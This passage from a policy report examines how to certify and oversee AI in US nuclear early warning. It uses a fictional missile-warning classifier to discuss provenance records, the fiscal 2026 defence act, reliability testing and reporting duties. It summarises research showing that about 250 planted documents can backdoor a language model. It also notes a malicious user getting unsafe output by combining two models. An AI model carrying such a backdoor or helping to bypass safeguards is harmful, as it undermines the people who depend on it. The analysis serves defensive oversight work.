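The records can also contain mistakes. After the June alerts, air force engineers checked more than 3,000 wires in over 400 of NORAD's circuits and corrected errors in the documentation as well as the wiring. A certifier could check Curlew's records by choosing 200 training sequences at random and asking the contractor to trace each one to a satellite recording or a simulator run. If the contractor can trace all 200, the certifier can be about 95% confident that less than 1.5% of the training set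 is untraceable.

### Choosing a format

Several public formats can hold this information. None was designed for nuclear forces, and each covers only part of what a certifier needs.

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard for recording where data came from. PROV describes an item's history as links between entities (such as a file or a model), activities (such as a training run) and agents (such as a contractor). In a PROV record for Curlew, a training run "used" the training set, version 7 "was generated by" that run, and the run "was associated with" the contractor. Software can follow these links backwards from an alert to its sources, or forwards from a faulty recording to every model trained on it.

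Datasheets and model cards are documents for people to read. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed the datasheet, a list of questions about why a dataset exists, how its makers collected and labelled it, and what it is unsuitable for. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card, which records a model's intended use and its performance under different conditions.

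SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for software bills of materials, and both can now describe AI models and datasets. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for them in version 3.0 in 2024. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added support for them in version 1.5 in 2023.

| Format | What it would show about Curlew | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| PROV | Every step from satellite recording to alert | Which details matter, because users decide what to record |
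| Datasheet | Most examples of launches are simulated | Later changes, unless someone updates it |
| Model card | Error rates for each category and sun angle | The individual files behind the model |
| SPDX or CycloneDX | The model, datasets, software and suppliers in version 7, with hashes | The order of events, and often the reasons for them |

A programme can use several of these formats together. PROV suits the internal history, a bill of materials suits the handover from contractor to air force, and a datasheet and model card can explain both to a commander. The choice between SPDX and CycloneDX matters less than whether the contractor fills in the fields on data, because a bill of materials in either format could list every software library in Curlew but describe the training data only vaguely.

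In May 2025 the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, issued guidance called *AI Data Security* with the civilian cyber agency CISA and other partners. It recommends provenance tracking, digital signatures, encryption and secure storage, and covers three risks in depth: the data supply chain, maliciously altered data, and drift, in which the data a system receives in use come to differ from its training data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists ten recommendations, mainly for civilian and defence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The first, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, is to verify that sources use "trusted, reliable, and accurate data". A digital signature cannot show that data are accurate, so someone still has to compare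 labels with other evidence. The guidance is not binding on the air force.

### What the fiscal 2026 defence act requires

Congress has passed binding provisions on AI security, but most of them protect data without requiring a record of where it came from. Section 1512 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI. The policy must address model tampering and supply chain attacks, and must set standards for auditing and monitoring systems to protect them from corruption and manipulation. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) does not mention provenance or lineage. The policy might still require a record of a model's origin, because an auditor can hardly show that nobody has corrupted the model without one, but the law leaves that decision to the Pentagon.

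*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Pentagon to write a security framework covering data poisoning, counterfeit parts and tampering, and then make its contractors follow it, for instance by amending the defence procurement rules. The Congressional Research Service lists poisoning and counterfeit parts under section 1512, but in the statute they appear in section 1513. The section also covers model weights and "data used in the development of such system", so Curlew's 60,000 sequences would fall under the framework. But the framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, the ones likely to interest attackers most, and a small image classifier may not qualify for priority despite its role.

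Section 6602, which has the intelligence agencies track how their AI performs, comes closest to a duty to record provenance. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, writes that this tracking includes documenting capabilities, limitations and data provenance. The section could cover a language model that an intelligence agency uses to summarise reports on a rival's missiles, but probably not Curlew, which belongs to a warning centre.

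There is little public evidence of how the Pentagon has carried out these sections. The deadlines for the section 1512 policy and for a report to Congress on current practices and gaps, due by 31 August 2026, have both passed, but the section does not require the Pentagon to publish either document. Section 1513 sets no deadline for its framework, only for a progress update to Congress by 16 June. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as forthcoming. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favour speed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in a January AI strategy memo that "speed wins".

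### Training on attacks that never happened

Warning centres have plenty of data on false alarms and almost none on real attacks. NORAD and the other command posts held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater. None involved an attack. The command posts held a further 3,703 routine conferences in those eighteen months, on other events the sensors picked up and on changes to the sensors.

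Even in 1980, the satellite system identified launches by comparing their infrared signatures with those of earlier Soviet tests and exercises. In an attack, many missiles might rise together through smoke or cloud, perhaps along unfamiliar paths. Developers have to simulate such an attack, and their assumptions become part of the training data.

The lineage record should therefore treat the simulator as a source in its own right, listing its version, settings and physical assumptions, and the real recordings its makers used to adjust it. If they adjusted the simulator until its plumes matched 500 real launches, and the contractor then tested Curlew on the same launches, the test would overstate Curlew's performance. Curlew would already have learned what those launches looked like from the simulator's data. A record that lists the recordings behind both the simulator and the test would reveal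 the overlap.

Simulated data can also contaminate later versions of a model. If exercise data reached the live system today, as it did in 1979, the archive might store it as a real event, and Curlew's next quarterly retraining could include it. Archived data therefore has to keep its mark of origin. Certifiers should also require separate error rates for real and simulated cases. A classifier with a 1% error rate on simulated launches and 9% on real ones has probably learned features of the simulator that real launches don't share.

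### Models with undisclosed training data

Developers of commercial language models rarely disclose their training data in full, because they treat it as a trade secret. The briefing tool probably runs on such a model, so its owner cannot trace the model to its sources. The owner can still record the vendor, the exact version, any data the contractor used for further training, and whatever the vendor has disclosed.

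Owners should state in the record what they do not know. SPDX provides the value NOASSERTION for facts about which the record's author makes no claim. A reviewer who sees it knows that the information is missing, whereas an empty field could mean there was nothing to report.

If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the owner cannot calculate a hash of it and may not notice when the vendor changes it. The contract should fix the version and require notice before any change. The owner can also run the same 200 test documents through the tool every week and investigate if the summaries start to omit different things. This would reveal a change in behaviour but not its cause.

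Section 1532 of the same defence act gives contractors another reason to record the base model. It bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or from several countries including China, although the Secretary of Defense can grant waivers. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a contractor could train one further and sell it under a new name. Without a record of the base model, the buyer might break the law without knowing it.

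Two commercial models from different vendors have probably learned from much of the same public text, so they may not be independent sources. Unless the vendors can show otherwise, the owner of a critical system should assume that the models share errors.

### How few documents can corrupt a model

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker's ability to corrupt a language model depends more on the number of documents planted in its training data than on their share of that data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 planted documents were enough to give each size a hidden flaw, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much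 text as the smallest.

The experiment tested only a simple flaw, in which a particular phrase made the model produce nonsense. It did not show that 250 documents could cause subtler damage, such as slanting an intelligence summary. Today's leading models are also far larger than any the team tested, and a real attacker would have to get the documents into the training data and past the developer's filters. Curlew learns from images, so the number 250 does not apply to it.

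For language models, though, the finding suggests that spot checks would work poorly. Suppose a training set has 10 million documents, 250 of them planted, and an inspector reads 10,000 chosen at random. Her sample has only about a 22% chance of including even one planted document, and she would still have to recognise it. If she read 100,000, the chance would rise to about 92%, but few inspectors could read that many carefully.

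Hashes and signatures expose tampering only if it happens after someone has signed the data. Any material planted earlier is signed along with the rest. The lineage record is more useful once a particular source comes under suspicion. Suppose the air force learns that a spy worked at a firm that labelled images for Curlew. It could look up the 2,400 sequences the firm labelled, every version trained on them and every alert those versions raised. Engineers could then relabel those sequences and retrain the model, instead of discarding all 60,000. The same record would show a rival where to tamper, so the air force would have to guard it closely.

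### A lineage record for Curlew

The fictional record below follows version 7 from its sources to the dawn alert. Four characters stand for each full hash.

| Step | What went in | What happened | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared recordings from four satellites | The air force exported them on 2 February and a firm labelled them | 24,600 real sequences (a41c) |
| 2 | HeatSim 5, a simulator with engine 77e0 and weather table 19bd | The contractor generated sequences in February | 40,000 simulated sequences (c093) |
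| 3 | a41c and c093 | Script 5d2e resampled the images on 3 March | 64,600 sequences (e8b7) |
| 4 | e8b7 | Script 0f66 discarded sequences shorter than eight seconds on 4 March | 60,000 sequences (3b19) |
| 5 | 3b19 and training code 9ac4 | The contractor trained the model from 10 to 12 March | Curlew version 7 (d752) |
| 6 | d752 and live images 6e0a from the third satellite | Curlew classified a hot spot at dawn on 14 May | A launch score of 0.94, and an alert |

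The fourth step removed 4,600 short sequences, all of them real, because the simulator makes every sequence ten seconds long. The category counts in the full record show that 3,100 of these were sunlight, which often flashes only briefly. Version 7 therefore learned from 700 real examples of sunlight instead of 3,800. An investigator who suspects that the dawn alert was a reflection can test for this fault by restoring the short sequences, retraining the model and checking whether the score falls.

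The radar in the same warning centre uses a classifier from a different contractor. Its record lists 30,000 real radar tracks (b55f) and 50,000 simulated ones (8d01) from a product called TrackGen 2, which contains engine 77e0 and noise table 42ca. No product or supplier name appears in both records. To compare them, a reviewer lists everything that each model descends from and looks for common entries:

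{a41c, c093, **77e0**, 19bd, 5d2e, e8b7, 0f66, 3b19, 9ac4} ∩ {b55f, 8d01, **77e0**, 42ca} = {77e0}

HeatSim and TrackGen are the same simulation engine sold under two names. One version turns simulated missile flights into infrared images and the other turns them into radar tracks. If the engine gets the flights wrong, both classifiers have learned the same mistake.

Matching hashes reveal only exact copies. If TrackGen used the engine's next release, with one line of code changed, the hashes of the two releases would not match, although the flaw might remain. The record should also show which earlier version each component came from, so that a search can lead back to the common ancestor. Even then, finding no common entry would not prove independence, because two firms could have made the same mistaken assumption separately.

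The classifiers may fail on different cases even though they share an engine. Their past errors cannot settle this, because Curlew's false alarms, about one a year, are too few to show how often the radar repeats them. Engineers should instead use software that does not contain the engine to create test cases that violate the engine's assumptions, such as missiles that climb more slowly than it allows. If both classifiers fail on the same cases, one of the contractors should retrain its model without the engine.

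## Approving software that keeps changing

If Curlew's contractor retrains the classifier without the shared simulation engine, the air force will receive version 8, but its test results will be for version 7. Cancelling the approval after every change would keep the flawed version in service until new tests finish, while carrying the approval over automatically would leave officers relying on tests of a different model. To avoid both, the approving office has to know which claim about Curlew each test supports and which claims the change affects.

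### Building an assurance case

An assurance case links each claim to its evidence. Kapusta and colleagues start with the broad claim that a system used within its defined scope will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life. They then break this into smaller, testable claims. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) adds that the case needs an argument explaining why evidence from test conditions supports a claim about the system in service.

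For Curlew, the explanation tests, crew trials and lineage records would fit together like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What would make the evidence out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Curlew rarely confuses launches with other events | Separate error rates for real and simulated recordings | Retraining, a recalibrated sensor or a new type of missile |
| Its explanations identify what influenced the score | At least 285 passes in 300 cases | Retraining or a new method of explanation |
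| Officers judge its alerts well | The trial with 60 watch officers | A new display, or explanations of a different kind |
| Radar would expose its errors | Lineage records, and tests for shared failures | New data or software in either system |
| The version in service is the one that passed | Matching hashes | Any change to the file |

Version 7 cannot support the fourth claim because its lineage record shows that it shares an engine with the radar software. Version 8 might support it, but retraining requires the contractor to repeat the tests behind the first two claims.

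The argument is the easiest part to neglect. If Curlew passes its tests on simulated launches, for example, somebody still has to write down why they believe the simulator is realistic. Richard and colleagues warn that test results can satisfy every step of a process without justifying the conclusion people draw from them.

In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the plane's safety case, an assurance case about safety, had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An approving office can guard against this assumption by paying a separate team to write the best case for rejecting the system.

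Kapusta and colleagues recommend that owners reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever they discover an unexpected risk. They list retraining as a common change that needs its own procedure. But they set no acceptable failure rate and do not specify who should do the assessment, so a programme could follow their framework and still approve a poor classifier.

### What nuclear certification asks of software

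American nuclear surety is mostly concerned with preventing unacceptable events. As set out in an older U.S. Air Force instruction, the Pentagon's safety standards require "positive measures" to prevent the inadvertent arming, launch or release of a weapon in normal and credible abnormal conditions. A certifier therefore has to ask whether software could ever contribute to such an event, however well it otherwise works.

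The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), a public manual amended in 2022, sets mandatory rules for this software. Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) reports that engineers were rewriting the manual in June 2025 and expected to publish a new edition that year, so the 2020 text may have been replaced.

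Software critical to nuclear safety goes through an extra review, which the Air Force calls a nuclear safety cross-check analysis. The reviewers are technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. They check that the program performs its safety-critical functions correctly and does nothing unintended that could violate nuclear safety.

A reviewer can check ordinary code for unintended functions by tracing every path that leads to a critical command. A neural network has no such paths, and its unintended functions may be responses to inputs that nobody has tried. Under this kind of review, it would be very hard to certify a network to perform a critical function. A developer could instead design the system so that the network can reach critical commands only through ordinary, certified code.

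Modifications can end a certification. Another Department of the Air Force manual treats some non-specialised equipment as certified without a separate review, but only while it is unmodified and used in its intended environment. A modification that could affect the equipment's software needs approval from the Air Force's nuclear safety office. The same passage covers steering and brakes, so it was almost certainly not written with classifiers in mind. If the rule applied to Curlew, though, every quarterly retraining would have to go back to the certifier. The public rules do not settle whether Curlew needs this certification, since it touches no weapon and the Pentagon's directives on certifying NC3 are classified.

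### STRATCOM's reliability figures

Strategic Command (STRATCOM) also wants to know how often nuclear systems work. The Nautilus Institute, a think tank, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a redacted copy of STRATCOM's June 2020 instruction on testing them. Peter Hayes, the institute's director (not the Hays of *On the Precipice*), explains the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

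The instruction defines weapon system reliability as the probability that a warhead will detonate at its target, excluding enemy action. Initial tests estimate this probability to a set precision, and follow-on tests check each year whether it has fallen by more than a set amount. STRATCOM redacted the amounts. To take an invented example, a service would need roughly 70 follow-on tests to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in reliability from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

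A service that cannot run enough tests must request a waiver that states the risk, the smallest decline it could still detect, and how it will reduce the risk. AI programmes could adopt this requirement. A contractor with only 5,000 successful trials would then have to state that it cannot rule out a failure rate of 6 in 10,000.

The services also report how reliably crews receive a valid order and complete every step in time. Hayes objects that STRATCOM does not include this figure when it calculates how likely a weapon is to arrive. He points out that if a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out the order 85% of the time, the combined figure is 76.5%. His numbers are hypothetical, and multiplying them assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. The omission still matters for AI because software that chooses the route for an order would affect the omitted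 figure.

Yearly figures can also hide a bad update. STRATCOM grades the radio links between its airborne launch control aircraft and the missile fields on their connectivity over the previous 12 months, rating 99% green and anything below 96% red. Suppose the fictional message router gets a new version every month, and testers send the same number of messages through each. Eleven versions fail to deliver 1% of them and one fails to deliver 10%. The average for the year is 98.25%, just short of green, even though one order in ten would not have arrived during the bad month. Testers would have to report results for each version to reveal the bad one.

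More broadly, Hayes complains that such numbers give commanders false confidence. He cites Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, who argued in 1987 that connectivity during a nuclear war cannot be expressed as one probability because it depends on too many assumptions. Carter's argument is a good reason not to treat peacetime results as forecasts of wartime performance. Hayes also speculates that the figures make a president more inclined to use nuclear weapons. He notes that the instruction has no measures for AI, though STRATCOM may have revised it since 2020.

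In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. He added that he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because its builders had put it together in many different ways 50 years earlier. A long record like this is good evidence that a system is reliable if the system hardly changes, but software updated every month never runs unchanged for long enough to build such a record.

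### Thirty thousand trials

Suppose a certifier wants 95% confidence that Curlew fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 events. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The certifier needs enough trials to make that chance 5% or less when p is 1 in 10,000:

(1 − 0.0001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The number of trials required is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate, or 30,000. A single failure raises it to about 47,400. If the contractor updates the model every month and each update invalidates the earlier test results, the testers have to complete about 1,000 trials a day without a failure.

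A computer could run 30,000 stored recordings through Curlew in hours. Finding 30,000 that represent what the system will encounter is much harder. The warning centre in the earlier example gets 1,000 ambiguous events a year, so collecting 30,000 would take 30 years, during which the contractor would retrain the model 120 times. If the trials include the people who use the system, each of the 60 watch officers would have to judge about 17 test alerts a day.

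The testing office can reuse a bank of recordings for each new version, as long as the contractor never sees it. Even then, repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. A model that fails on exactly 1 event in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the contractor submits 20 such models that fail on different events, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The office should therefore count rejected versions as part of the evidence.

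Even 30,000 passes would count only for events like those in the test bank, which contains no recordings of a large attack.

### Civil regulators and the British rulebook

In 2024, three civil nuclear regulators (the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission) jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper states that no method exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component within a system will fail. It adds that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety, and that past results can quickly become obsolete if a system adapts in service. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

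The regulators would rely on the design around the AI to make the whole system reliable. They recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, independent layers of defence, and conventional software that limits what the AI can output. If every output within those limits is safe, an unexpected failure of the AI matters much less. They also recommend dividing large AI systems into modules so that engineers can trace a fault to one part.

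The message router fits this approach well, because ordinary code could restrict it to approved paths. For Curlew, ordinary code could let the classifier raise an alert but never cancel one from radar, which would limit missed warnings but not false alarms. A nuclear plant can usually shut its reactor down when in doubt, but a warning centre has no equivalent safe option, because ignoring a doubtful alert and acting on it could both be disastrous.

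The paper also treats a new setting as a change, even if the software stays the same. In its example, an operator takes a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building and moves it to a room with safety equipment. By the same logic, Curlew's approval for one satellite's images should not extend to images from a new satellite.

Britain has binding rules for military AI in general, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It directs teams on governance, development and assurance throughout an AI system's life, including quality, safety and security, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. It makes people answerable for each stage, whereas the civil regulators concentrate on engineering that contains failures. A programme needs both,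 but neither document sets an acceptable failure rate for a missile-warning classifier.

### The Pentagon's faster routes

The rest of the Pentagon is moving towards quicker approval. Programmes on its software acquisition pathway, which dates from 2020, are expected to field a first usable version within about a year of first spending money on development, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. In March 2025 Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for software.

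A second reform concerns the authorisation to operate, the formal permission to run software on a military network. Officials traditionally grant it for a fixed period and review it after major changes. Under continuous authorisation, they approve the way a team builds, secures and monitors its software, and the team can then release updates without a new authorisation each time. The team must constantly monitor its security controls, actively defend against attacks and secure its software supply chain. These conditions concern cybersecurity, so version 8 of Curlew could meet them all and still misclassify sunlight as missiles more often than version 7 did.

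The January 2026 AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, goes much further. In it, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He reasons that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that commercial models are improving so fast that forces using models months or years old will fall behind. He also expects units to learn more from using AI in the field and reporting back within days than from central planning.

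The strategy therefore calls for the latest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in that time would again require 1,000 trials a day. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. He said in a speech, reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

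The strategy's public text does not mention nuclear weapons or exempt their certification, although its classified annex might. The Air Force's nuclear software manual is a departmental rule, not a statute, so the wording appears to let the board waive parts of it. This does not show that the board has waived any part or would. NSPM-11 has since also ordered rapid onboarding of new models, but the assessment framework under section 1533 is not due until June 2027.

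### Evidence that ages without an update

Some AI systems change even when nobody updates them. Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is that test evidence remains valid until somebody declares a change to the system. That assumption fails for AI agents that keep a memory of earlier work, because the stored memory affects what they do next.

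In one fictional scenario, an agent maintains a picture of activity at sea and hands it from one watch officer to the next. The agent passes on its own inferences with the original observations, without marking which is which. Its behavior has changed since it passed testing, but its software and version number have not, so nothing prompts a retest.

The briefing tool could develop the same fault if its owner gave it a memory. In March it might infer from one ambiguous report that a rival's missiles are dispersing, and three months later present this to a commander as established fact. The concern is practical because the Pentagon launched the Agent Network programme in June 2026 to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon has promised to test and oversee it rigorously.

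Richard and colleagues suggest that testers first run the agent many times from the same starting point to learn how much its behaviour normally varies. If the briefing tool normally omits an important fact in 2 to 5 of every 100 identical runs, a result of 4 is within the normal range, but testers should investigate a result of 15. They also suggest that the owner could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and compare how the two versions respond to a sample of the same live inputs. An unusual difference would reopen the approval. Where evidence is missing, they recommend that the approval state the conditions under which it expires and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

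The study covers agents, not classifiers like Curlew. It infers the problems from how agents work rather than demonstrating them in military trials, and many of the methods it recommends have never been validated for command and control. It also does not specify how large a change should trigger a retest, the number a certifier would most want. Still, the point about memory follows from how these systems are designed and does not depend on any new method.

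### Ways to keep an approval valid

The simplest option is to freeze the model. If the air force keeps version 7 for two years, its test results will still apply to the software in use. But the air force will give up every improvement in that time, including the removal of the shared engine, and the model won't adapt to new threats. If a rival builds a missile with a dimmer plume, for example, the frozen classifier will keep missing it. A milder option is to update less often. Curlew's contractor doesn't have to retrain every quarter, and with yearly updates the 30,000 trials would come to about 82 a day.

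Modular approval divides the system into parts and certifies each one separately. The January strategy also calls for modular designs, so that programmes can replace components quickly. If a neural network classifies the images and a readable rule combines its score with radar, the contractor can replace the network without changing the rule. This saves work on the parts, but someone still has to test the whole system because the parts can interact badly. If version 8 of the network ranks events exactly as version 7 did but gives more extreme scores, more events will pass the threshold of 0.90, even though the threshold has not changed. In an experiment on language models that Richard and colleagues describe, a malicious user got unsafe outputs from a combination of two models 43% of the time, while each model alone complied less than 3% of the time.

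A certifier can also agree in advance on which changes are acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices, whose makers can submit a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them. For Curlew, the plan might allow retraining on new recordings from the same four satellites if error rates stay within set limits. The air force could not then respond quickly to anything the plan did not foresee. Small changes can also add up. If each update may raise the share of missed launches by 0.2 percentage points, ten updates could take it from 1% to 3% without breaking the rule. The plan should therefore compare every version with the last one that passed a full review, not with the one before it.

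In shadow running, version 8 processes the same live data as version 7, but the officers do not see version 8's output. Engineers can then examine every event on which the two versions disagree. This is the best way to find out how a new version handles real sensor data, but it takes time. In 90 days the warning centre would see about 250 ambiguous events, and even if version 8 handled every one correctly, that would rule out only failure rates above about 1.2%. The trial would almost certainly not include an attack, and it would not show how officers respond to the new version.

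The testing office can use the lineage record to decide which tests to repeat. If only the radar's training data has changed, the office needs to retest the radar's performance and check whether its errors still differ from Curlew's, but it does not need to repeat Curlew's explanation tests. This saves the most effort when a change is confined to one component, but little when a contractor retrains a neural network, because a few hundred new examples of sunlight may alter how the network classifies launches. Changes that leave no entry in the record, such as an agent's growing memory or a rival's new missile, would not trigger a retest.

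These methods work best together. Curlew's owner could freeze each version between yearly releases, use the lineage record to choose the tests and run the new version in shadow before it takes over.

### When delay is the bigger danger

Slow approval can leave a known flaw in service, as with the shared engine, or a security hole that an attacker has already found. It can also waste time without improving safety. Kapusta and colleagues describe separate offices for safety, cybersecurity and ethics that make developers rerun tests or write slightly different reports on the same system. A single assurance case could remove that duplication without dropping any test.

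Some arithmetic supports the case for speed. Version 7 gives about one false alarm a year. If version 8 would give one every five years, each year of further testing adds 0.8 false alarms on average. Suppose that releasing version 8 immediately carries a 5% chance of a flaw that causes a false alarm every week, and that the operators would take four weeks to notice and restore version 7. That risk adds an average of 0.2 false alarms (5% of four). On these numbers, the air force should release version 8 now.

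The calculation depends on the operators noticing the flaw. If version 8 fails to recognise one type of missile, no alarm will sound and nobody will have a reason to restore version 7 until a rival launches that missile. The January strategy relies on failures to speed up learning. This is reasonable when mistakes show up soon and staff can correct them, as with software that drafts emails or predicts worn parts, but it does not work for errors that would first appear in a nuclear attack.

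An approving office can therefore quickly review changes that it can easily observe and reverse, and be strict with the rest. The rules below show how this might work for a critical system. The time periods are illustrative.

| Change | What has to happen first | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A security patch that leaves the model alone | Matching hashes for the model, and identical outputs on the sealed test bank | The testing office, within a day |
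| Retraining within the agreed plan | New error rates, 300 new explanation cases, tests for failures shared with radar, and 90 days in shadow | The testing office |
| A new simulator, data supplier or model design | All of the above, and new crew trials | The certifier |
| A new sensor or a new use | A review of the whole assurance case | The certifier |
| An urgent fix for a dangerous fault | A test of the fix, a run through the sealed bank, and the old version ready to restore | A named senior officer, for 30 days at most |
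| No change to the software, but evidence of drift or a new type of missile | Tests of the affected claims within 30 days | The certifier, who decides whether the approval stands |

The urgent route is the easiest to abuse, because programme staff in a hurry can call any update a fix. The 30-day limit helps only if the approval lapses automatically and the same officer cannot renew it. If the full tests are not complete by then, the air force should go back to the old version or, if that version's fault is too dangerous, take Curlew's alerts off the screen and rely on the other sensors.

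## Setting out who must be told what, and when

The air force can take Curlew's alerts off the screen only if someone with the authority to do so learns that the classifier has a fault. A watch officer will usually see the fault first, but the certifier decides whether to remove the alerts, and the crew of another warning centre may be relying on the same software. Reporting rules have to ensure that each of them gets the facts they need in time to act.

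### Four kinds of report

An inventory lists the AI systems a command uses and what it uses them for. A change notice goes to the approving offices before a system is changed from the version they tested. An incident report describes a wrong output, including a near miss, where somebody caught the error before it did harm. A periodic assessment covers a longer period of service to determine whether the approval should stand.

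The table gives one version of each for a critical system. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Report | From and to | Trigger | Deadline | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The system's owner to the certifier, who sends totals to the legislature | A system enters service, gets a new use or leaves service | Before first use, with a full list every year | Owner, use, model version, tier, and where the output goes |
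| Change notice | The owner to the testing office and certifier | A new version, data source, sensor, display or alert threshold, or a waiver of any rule | Before the change, or within 24 hours for an urgent fix | What changed, which claims in the assurance case it affects, and how to restore the old version |
| Incident report | The crew to the certifier and higher command | A false alert, a missed launch or a lost message, whether or not anyone acted on it | Minutes to days, depending on the grade | What the system produced, what people did, and the logs |
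| Periodic assessment | The testing office to the certifier and legislature | The calendar, or an unusual run of incidents | Yearly | Error counts for each version, signs of drift, and overdue repairs |

The time limit for reporting an incident has to start when somebody discovers the error. A missed launch sets off no alarm, so staff may find it only weeks later, when they compare Curlew's log with launches that other sensors recorded, such as a rival's missile tests.

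US civilian agencies already compile inventories of their AI uses every year, but the White House budget office has exempted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from its rules on these inventories.

### The duties now in American law

Most of the Pentagon's public duties to report on AI concern autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Basumallik and colleagues explain that a person could do this without controlling the weapon by hand, for example by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

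Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before its use in operations. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Congress has added three reporting duties, one in each of three successive defence acts:

- The fiscal 2024 act requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and to explain the reasons.
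- The fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports, through December 31, 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver.
- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice to the same committees within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon or technology, give the reason for the waiver and say how long the Pentagon expects it to last. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex.

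Section 1061 is a good model for a change notice because it specifies the recipient, the deadline and the contents. However, it does not require a second notice if the Pentagon extends a waiver beyond the expected date. Basumallik and colleagues would require an update for each extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

In June 2026, NSPM-11 gave Defense Secretary Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. If he has changed it, the committees are due a briefing under the 2024 duty.

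Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 act creates an AI Futures Steering Committee under the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By January 31, 2027, the committee must send Congress a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most tasks). It must also analyse how such AI would affect military networks and operations, assess what adversaries are doing, and propose guardrails to preserve appropriate human decision-making.

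Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the committee will have much time for this. The law gave the Pentagon until April 1, 2026, to set it up and requires it to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before the report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June, no public document showed whether it existed.

None of these duties requires a report on nuclear decision support. The directive covers weapon systems, including the functions by which a weapon finds and tracks targets, so it does not cover Curlew, which belongs to a warning centre, or the briefing tool, which writes summaries. The steering committee could discuss both, and its mandate on human decision-making is a good reason to, but its report could comply without mentioning nuclear forces. Section 1533 requires briefings when its assessment team reaches a milestone, but these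 concern the team's progress, not faults in particular systems. Classified rules for NC3 may well require reports of false warnings, but outsiders cannot check this.

### What the fiscal 2027 bills would add

The House bill for fiscal 2027 would create the first department-wide duty to report AI incidents. Section 1501, in the text that a subcommittee published in May as part of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require "prompt reporting" to an official whom the Secretary of Defense designates. The duty covers four kinds of incident, in which an AI system

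- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm,
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits,
- materially degrades performance or reliability in real or realistic conditions, or
- behaves in a way that could, in reasonably foreseeable circumstances, have caused significant harm.

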